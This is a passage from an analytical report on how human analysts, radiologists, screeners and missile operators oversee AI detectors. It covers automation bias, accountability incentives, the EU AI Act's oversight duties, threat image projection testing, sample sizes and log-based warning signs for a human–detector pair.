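The timed scheme had a clearer effect. Both ratios fell in the two groups that saw explanations, and the fall was significant in the group that saw ChatGPT's reasons. People used only about 20 of the 30 seconds allowed per review. The researchers conclude that haste made people rely more on the AI, and one participant admitted to just going along with it. But greater reliance alone would have raised relative AI reliance. A fall in both ratios means that people rejected more good advice and accepted more bad advice.

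Participants put in extra effort under the loss scheme, but they had very little useful information to work with. People can hardly tell these reviews apart, and advice that is right half the time doesn't help with a choice between two answers. ChatGPT's reasons didn't help either, because the researchers told it which label to defend and it could have defended the other just as readily. The penalty didn't change the best answer, since both kinds of mistake cost 80 cents and nobody could decline to answer. At 55% accuracy, a participant could expect to lose 8.5 cents per review, although a guaranteed hourly wage limited the losses.

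The experiment shows that a bonus scheme can make people take longer to decide without deciding better, so longer decision times are poor evidence of better decisions. It doesn't show that effort is wasted in a SOC, where an analyst who can open another log may find new evidence in an extra minute.

The ten-cent penalties in the film-question experiments also did little to stop people following bad advice. Managers may struggle to select cautious staff instead, because questionnaires about risk can give conflicting results. In the hotel-review study, one questionnaire classed 65% of participants as risk-loving, while another classed 70% of the same people as risk-averse.

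### Decisions that an analyst can defend

Professionals are rarely fined for a mistake, but they may have to explain it. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, interviewed 12 threat intelligence analysts, detection engineers and chief information security officers. "Infobesity" means information overload. The interviewees alternated between deferring to AI tools and doubting them, and had established routines for resolving disagreements with a tool. The prospect of scrutiny influenced when they overrode a tool, because they wanted to be able to defend the decision later.

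They also described having to read and verify confidence scores, highlighted evidence and records of where data came from. Singh and Mulgund call this "explanation load". Some of this work probably improves decisions, and some of it only makes them easier to defend.

Twelve interviews can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is or whether it leads to worse decisions. The cost rule shows how the motive could do so. Suppose, as before, that a missed threat is as bad for the organisation as 20 checks, so its threshold for checking is 5%. An analyst who closes a flagged alert that turns out to be real faces an inquiry, which is as bad for them as 100 checks. If the detector had called the same case harmless, the analyst could blame the detector, and the miss would be only as bad for them as four checks.

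| Detector's verdict | Analyst checks if the chance of a threat exceeds | Organisation wants a check above |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless | 25% | 5% |

This analyst follows the detector more, both when it flags a case and when it clears one, without having a higher opinion of it. They waste checks on flagged cases with a 1–5% chance of being real and neglect cleared cases with a 5–25% chance. The two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study who feared legal consequences described the first of these errors. A trust questionnaire would not detect the problem, nor would a lecture on automation bias fix it.

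Accountability could also push people the other way, if reviewers expect independent reasoning and don't accept the tool's output as an excuse. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* cites a 2023 study by Gazit and colleagues, who found that responsibility led business managers to use AI advice less appropriately. The managers only reported what they would do, so the study did not observe their actual decisions. To test the effect of accountability, researchers would need to tell a randomly chosen group of analysts that they will have to justify their decisions, and include both false positives and false negatives from the detector.

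A SOC can make the personal consequences of the two kinds of error more equal. If it reviews only the cases where an analyst overruled a detector that was right, analysts will soon learn not to overrule. It should also review cases where an analyst followed a detector that was wrong, and judge both by what the analyst could have known at the time.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. A Patriot battery uses radar and software to classify airborne objects, and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. One of the aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery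 had mistaken the aircraft for a radar-homing missile and fired under its self-defence rules. The board of inquiry found several contributory factors, including a failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot missile defence a substantial success over the whole campaign. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly aircraft far outnumbered hostile missiles.

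The two shootings amount to one wrongful engagement per 20,000 or so sorties. Batteries probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the false-alarm rate per observation was far lower. Yet two of the 11 engagements were of friendly aircraft. Even an extremely low false-alarm rate can be too high when real targets are this rare and a false alarm kills the crew.

The Board identified three shortfalls. The electronic system for telling friend from foe worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to deliberate, but was inappropriate when many friendly aircraft were flying.

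These findings don't establish that individual operators showed automation bias, because the army had chosen the procedure and taught them to trust the system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue more generally in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the organisation is at fault if standing procedures tell personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. They also cite the opposite failure, in which the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the paper describes as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. Extreme harm and extreme stress evidently don't always push people towards trusting the system.

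The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That helps only if they have other information to use, such as data from other radars or agreed corridors for returning aircraft.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a simplified version of this task on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, some with features partly or wholly hidden, and had 10 or 7 seconds for each. They then usually saw scripted advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst",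 which was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident about AI.

The curve counts changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it measures how far advice moved people, not how often it misled them. Few people were at the expert end, where 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, where guessing would have got 50%, and taking advice is reasonable for someone who can barely do the task.

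Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for operators, because junior personnel do this kind of identification and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. The results of the 2026 study, which they wrote with a third researcher, cast doubt on that assumption. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

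| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of easier trials where it was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
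| Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The third row adjusts for practice accuracy, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, although the two groups' trust scores were almost equal. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains the difference but don't claim to have proved it. The public sample had also taken the test about three years earlier and came from nine countries.

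The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. Only about half the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected nearly all the correct advice. The count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice, so it can't show whether cadets are too reluctant to accept good advice.

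A large survey with random assignment is good at showing whether a particular detail, such as a description of a detector's testing, changes people's responses, but it can't show how often operators follow a detector's mistakes. Cadets are still students, and both groups judged pictures alone, without a crew, a commander or a procedure that fires unless someone intervenes. The scenario described grave harm, but wrong answers hurt nobody and no one had to justify them. Participants also couldn't change an answer unless they received advice, so the test doesn't measure how people respond when a detector misses a threat without giving advice.

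### How much the analyst contributes

When a shared decision goes wrong, people usually hold the analyst accountable. Douer and Meyer call the duties a person must answer for role responsibility, and the person's actual influence on the outcome causal responsibility. Their measure of the latter, introduced earlier, is

share = H(decision, given the detector's output) / H(decision)

H is the uncertainty of a decision in bits. It is 1 when the decision could equally well go either way and 0 when the decision is certain.

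The table pairs the earlier analyst, who has a d′ of 1.5 and is right 77% of the time when working alone, with four detectors. It uses the same assumptions as before and the ideal criteria.

| Detector right | Analyst overrules it | Analyst's share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 25% of the time | 81% |
| 77% | 15% | 62% |
| 93% | 1.8% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

With the 93% detector, for example, the final decision is "threat" half the time, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The analyst agrees with the detector 98.2% of the time, so the uncertainty remaining after the detector's verdict is −0.982 × log₂(0.982) − 0.018 × log₂(0.018), or 0.13 bits. The analyst's share is therefore 13%.

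The analyst is equally skilled in every row, and the job description could always be to review each case and make the final decision. With the 99% detector, however, an ideal analyst would change about one decision in 6,000. Douer and Meyer warn that holding an analyst in this position responsible for bad outcomes may expose them to unjustified legal liability and self-blame.

The analyst's share should rise when the analyst and the detector's designer weigh errors differently. In Douer and Meyer's calculations for a detector with three times the person's d′, the person's share is under 10% if the two use similar criteria and reaches 40–50% if their criteria differ more than tenfold. A rational analyst relies less on a detector, even an excellent one, if its designer cared much less about misses than the analyst does.

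A larger share is not necessarily better. An analyst who ignored the detector and flipped a coin would have a share of 100%, because the share measures how much influence the analyst has, not whether that influence helps. Real analysts overrule good detectors more often than an ideal analyst would, so their share is probably higher than the table suggests and their accuracy lower. The measure is most useful before an organisation assigns someone to oversee a detector, because a very small share suggests that the post may add accountability without much control.

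### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

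These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the law took effect on 27 July, and the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, many AI medical devices, including mammography detectors, fall into that second group. The Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from one of the main high-risk categories, so Article 14 probably won't apply to many SOC detectors. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to airport security equipment, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when writing rules for that equipment. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

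An organisation could meet the wording of Article 14 and still have an overseer who changes only one decision in 6,000. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since videos about the weaknesses of medical AI made no significant difference to radiologists' errors in the mammography experiments. The two reliance ratios would be a better test of whether oversight works.

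## Training analysts and checking the pair in service

Analysts who can tell a detector's good advice from bad when it goes live may no longer be able to a year later, after two updates and a change in the attacks. Ordinary work gives them little feedback to correct their judgement, so an organisation has to provide it and watch for signs that the analysts and detector are performing worse together.

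### Why ordinary work teaches little

People learn how far to trust a detector by comparing its verdicts with the truth. In detection work they often learn the truth late, as when a cancer is found two years after a clear mammogram, and sometimes they never learn it. They are also more likely to find out about false alarms than about misses. If a Tier 1 analyst escalates a harmless alert, Tier 2 will find out and may tell the analyst, but if the analyst closes a real one, usually nobody looks at it again.

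In the shift with 590 alerts, 95 of them real, suppose the analyst escalates 86 of the real alerts and 50 of the false ones. Tier 2 can complain about the 50, but nobody knows about the nine threats the analyst closed. The analyst would naturally conclude that they should escalate less, which is a mistake if missing a threat is far worse than checking a false alert.

Laboratory work suggests that what people hear about their misses affects their criterion. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) argues that people miss so many rare targets because they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. If 10 bags in 1,000 hold a weapon and a screener raises five false alarms, an equal number of misses means missing half the weapons. The researchers gave participants false feedback about how many targets they had missed, and detection improved.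 An employer can't lie to its staff, but it can tell them about real misses they would otherwise never hear of.

SANS instructor Matt Bromiley told Help Net Security that analysts can learn in a classroom how a tool fails and what to verify, but they need practice to learn how much to doubt a particular output. He thinks most security teams lack the instruments to provide that practice.

### Reopening closed cases and reviewing disagreements

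The most direct way to get feedback is to fully investigate a random sample of closed alerts. In the example, nine of the 454 closed alerts are real, or about one in 50. If each investigation takes ten minutes, finding one missed threat takes more than eight hours on average. This is a slow way to teach analysts, but it is the only one of these methods that estimates how many real threats they are closing.

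Reviewing disagreements finds errors much faster. When there are only two possible answers and the analyst and detector disagree, one of them must be wrong. In the earlier table of 100 cases, they disagreed on 26, and those 26 included 18 of the analyst's 25 errors. The review has to include cases where the detector was right and cases where the analyst was right, or it will teach analysts to defer to the detector always or never. It also requires the analyst to record an answer before seeing the detector's, at least on some cases.

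Reviewing only the disagreements misses the seven cases that the analyst and the detector both got wrong, because they agreed on those. A team therefore also needs to review a random sample of the agreements.

A third method is to insert cases whose answers the organisation already knows. The analyst can then learn the right answer within seconds, and the organisation can control how often threats appear.

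### Threat image projection

Many airports insert test cases through threat image projection (TIP). The principle is older than airport screening: Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a suggestion about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Broadbent discussed in 1964. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how it works for cabin bags:

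1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats. The airport they studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images, showing each item from four angles.
2. The system selects a small share of passengers' bags, 2.9% at this airport, and adds a threat to the X-ray image at a random position.
3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one.
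4. If it had, the screener examines the image again without the added threat, because the real bag still needs a decision. If it hadn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
5. If the screener clears an image that contains an added threat, the system reports the miss.
6. The system records every hit and miss, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate.

At many airports under European rules, a screener whose score is below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

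Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 professional screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. The X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection, so the results describe screeners working alone. The researchers compared these results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did better on TIP also did better on covert tests. The researchers estimated that a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher would raise a screener's chance of passing a covert test from the average of 79% to about 85%.

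TIP gives some indication of which screeners detect more, but it overstates how much they detect, since hit rates were higher on TIP than on covert tests. It also leaves out false alarms, which the system couldn't count properly because screeners reject many bags for liquids or electronics. A screener who presses the button more often will therefore get a better score.

These results don't establish that TIP improves detection. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, recommends it to keep officers searching persistently when real threats are rare, and the laboratory work on rare targets makes that effect plausible. At the airport, the average TIP hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images. The screeners had many chances to get used to them. An average screener took 345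 tests in six months, and two libraries with four views of each item hold about 500 items, so each item would come up more than once a year.

Screeners may also recognise a test because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 TIP images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, because the item seemed to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle, or because no terrorist would put it there. One example from the interviews was a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, 65% were judged unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with a threat added to a bag. A screener who learns to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

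The obvious remedy is to put more of the threats in bags, but Riz à Porta and colleagues would keep some in trays so that screeners keep looking there. They also suggest preparing complete images of bags with threats inside and checking each for realism. Such images work only where screeners can't see the real bag. Prepared images of harmless bags would also let an airport measure false alarms.

Even if tests are perfectly realistic, a screener who has seen threats only in tests may press the button, learn that this isn't a test, and conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

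CREST warns that other fields may not be able to make realistic enough test cases. A SOC can copy the alert from a confirmed intrusion and change the names and times, but it also has to plant matching records in every system the analyst might open. Otherwise analysts will learn that an alert without these records is a test. Someone must also be ready to cancel the case before a colleague isolates a machine because of it.

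A SOC or clinic testing how analysts and the detector work together should include threats the detector misses and harmless cases it flags, because threats it flags correctly show little about how analysts handle its mistakes.

### How many test threats are enough

The number of test threats needed to estimate a hit rate p to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

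For a hit rate of 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, the required sample size n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62. A margin of five points requires about 246.

| Who is measured | Threats with a known answer | Time to reach 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Screener with TIP | 345 in six months | About five weeks |
| Radiologist reading 5,000 examinations a year, 7 cancers per 1,000 | 35 a year | 21 months |
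| SOC with one confirmed intrusion a month | 12 a year | Just over five years |

By the time the SOC has its 62 intrusions, it will probably have a different detector and different analysts. A unit that sees few threats therefore can't measure its hit rate from real cases alone.

Comparing people takes more tests than measuring one person. If two analysts each have a hit rate near 80% on 62 threats, the difference between their rates has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Buser and colleagues calculated how many TIP tests each screener needs for reliable scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 tests, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They advise at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job. More tests were needed as the average hit rate approached 100%, because tests that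 nearly everyone passes are less informative.

Detecting a decline is even harder. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a hit rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, a team needs about 290 test threats before the change and another 290 after it.

A small unit can pool its analysts and report one figure for the team, or share test cases with similar organisations. The analysts have to judge different threats, though. Twelve analysts judging the same five threats give 60 answers, but if one threat is unusually hard, most of the team will miss it.

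A small unit can also settle for detecting only large drops in its hit rate. If the team's true hit rate is 80%, it will miss seven or more of 15 test threats less than 2% of the time, so seven misses are a good reason to investigate. This rule will detect a drop to 50% about 70% of the time. A drop to 70% would usually go unnoticed.

### Right verdicts and wrong reasons

Many SOCs have thousands of closed alerts, each with a verdict and a short note from the analyst. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) gives a reason for caution about treating these records as known answers when scoring the detector or training the next one.

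In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe took a test of six cases built from real alarms at that SOC. Each analyst had 30 minutes for the six cases, using their normal tools but no AI. They decided whether each case was a true or a false alarm and wrote down why. Three reviewers accepted a reason if it showed an understanding of the cause or would be useful to another analyst.

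| Case | Right verdict, out of 12 | Right verdict with a valid reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | 11 | 1 |
| Machine contacting an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection check | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi retransmission | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | 10 | 4 |

The analysts gave the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but the right verdict and a valid reason in only 22 (31%). That is 37% of the right verdicts. (The abstract's 39% leaves out verdicts with no reason at all, and the case-by-case results add up to 23, not 22.)

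Guessing explains part of the gap between correct verdicts and valid reasons. If all 12 failures were unlucky guesses, about 12 of the correct verdicts were probably lucky ones. That leaves 48, more than twice the number with valid reasons. Moosmann and colleagues think the analysts relied largely on intuition, but accept that some may have known the reason and written it badly. Analysts had five minutes per case, and some notes just repeated the name of the alert. Neither experience nor confidence was associated with better reasons. Analysts often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the list of the company's machines.

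A study of twelve analysts at one SOC can't show how accurate closure notes are elsewhere. Its correct answers are also open to question, because it scores the Windows case as a false alarm but a footnote calls it a true one. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy drops to 75%. The discrepancy suggests that it is hard to establish the truth about an alert, even for researchers working with the SOC that received it.

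If an organisation scores its detector against closure verdicts that are right 83% of the time, a perfect detector will appear to be wrong on 17% of cases, and one that copies every mistake the analysts made will appear perfect. Threat verdicts are even less reliable because real threats are rare. If analysts are right about 83% of both the real and the false alerts in the 590-alert queue, they will mark about 163 as threats, of which only 79 will be real. They will also mark about 16 real threats as harmless. Tier 2 may correct the false alarms, but the missed threats will stay in the records as harmless, and the next detector trained on those records will learn to ignore them.

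The written reasons are even riskier as training data for an assistant that writes verdicts, because it could learn to give vague or mistaken reasons for mostly correct conclusions. A SOC should record the analyst's verdict separately from the established truth, and treat a case as having a known answer only if someone has investigated it independently. The note would be more useful if it named the record that settled the case, so that a reviewer could open that record. Moosmann and colleagues also recommend regular exercises in explaining decisions, which would at least show whether the problem is understanding or writing.

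### Practising with the detector's mistakes

General warnings about AI seem to have little effect. Videos about its weaknesses made no significant difference to the radiologists described earlier, and Sánchez reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. That trial shows such training isn't sufficient, but a comparison with untrained physicians is needed to find out whether it helps at all.

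Practice on a particular system's mistakes, with immediate feedback, looks more promising. In Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, people learned within 50 trials to reject most of an overconfident AI's wrong answers, though they saw far more errors than analysts would in a SOC or a clinic. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggested that feedback is also what makes explanations useful.

A sensible training session would use recorded local cases, including some of the detector's false alarms and misses. The analyst answers, sees the detector's verdict, answers again and then learns the truth. The session has to contain far more detector errors than a normal shift, or analysts would see hardly any, but this could teach them to doubt every verdict. It should therefore end with a block of cases at the usual error rate, and analysts should be told what that rate is.

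The team can judge the result on fresh cases a few weeks later. Relative self-reliance should rise without a matching fall in relative AI reliance.

### Whether analysts lose unaided skill

Analysts who always have a detector may become worse at working without one. The best-known evidence is the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study described earlier. After the centres introduced AI, the share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell by six percentage points. The study covered 1,443 examinations, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a fall. But it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so a change in patients or workload could have caused the fall.

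Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without a commercial AI detector, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

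| Doctors | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The detector helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Three of the experienced doctors found more than before, and three found fewer.

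This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also counted polyps by estimated size, while the Polish study counted adenomas.

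The two studies may both be right, because they measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish situation is the relevant one for an organisation that uses a detector every day, because its analysts would have to work unaided as soon as the detector broke down.

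A little evidence also points in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the later, independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. With so few people, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

A cautious team can have analysts judge a random share of cases without the detector. This keeps them in practice and lets the team check whether their unaided hit rate is changing. The share can be small if the detector is much better than the analysts, because errors are then more likely on unaided cases.

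### Warning signs in the logs

Logs are easier to monitor than hit rates, and they can show a problem before there have been enough real threats to measure those rates. But no pattern in the logs proves that the pair is failing, and each of those below can have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Possible trouble | Possible innocent cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector near 100% | Analysts accept every verdict | The detector is excellent, or its cases are easy | Insert cases the detector gets wrong |
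| Closure times no longer vary with difficulty | Analysts have stopped investigating hard cases | A new tool gathers the evidence for them | Compare accuracy on hard cases before and after |
| Most overrides come from one shift or person | One analyst distrusts the detector, or the others have given up checking | That shift gets different alerts, or that person gets the hard ones | Compare overrides within one type of alert, and find out how many were right |
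| Displayed confidence shifts after an update | The new scores are miscalibrated | The new version separates threats better, or the traffic changed that week | Run the same old cases through both versions |

Agreement is the easiest of these measures to misread, because even an ideal analyst would agree with the 93% detector in the earlier example 98.2% of the time. But if analysts overturn none of 20 inserted errors, they are probably catching fewer than 15% of the detector's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, the joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that fatigue and short staffing may worsen automation bias, so it makes sense to compare agreement on well-staffed and short-staffed days.

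When overrides are few, one analyst can also make many of them by chance. If five analysts are equally likely to override the detector and there are ten overrides in a month, one analyst will make at least half of them about one month in six. A manager who calls that analyst in to discuss it may discourage the only team member who still checks the detector's output.

If scores rise after an update, the team can run old cases through both versions to find out whether the software or the incoming cases changed. The new version will score the old cases higher if the software changed, and the same if only the incoming cases did. Either way, the team needs recent cases with known answers to check whether the detector is still correct 90% of the time when it shows "90%".

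### When to retest and when to withdraw

The joint radiology statement recommends monitoring a system's accuracy after its introduction in case it drifts. A team should repeat its local test after any new version or confirmed warning sign, and whenever it changes the criterion, the display, the data source or the rule about which cases a person sees. If an update affects only the scores, the team can start by testing the detector alone, but it needs to test a new display with analysts.

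The case for withdrawing a detector is strongest when analysts do worse with it than without it on local cases, by more than chance would explain, with misses and false alarms weighted by the harm each does to the organisation. If this is true for only one type of case, such as logins, the SOC can switch the detector off for those and keep it for types where it still works well, such as emails.

When a team suspects that the detector is missing a class of threat, waiting for statistical proof is unwise because a small unit might need years to get it. The team can first suspend whatever the detector does without human review, such as closing alerts, and go back to the previous version while it investigates. In the earlier example, suspending automatic closure would return 464 weak alerts to the queue each day, adding more than six hours of work at 49 seconds per alert. The organisation needs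 to decide beforehand who would do that work, who can order the suspension, and which results would end it.
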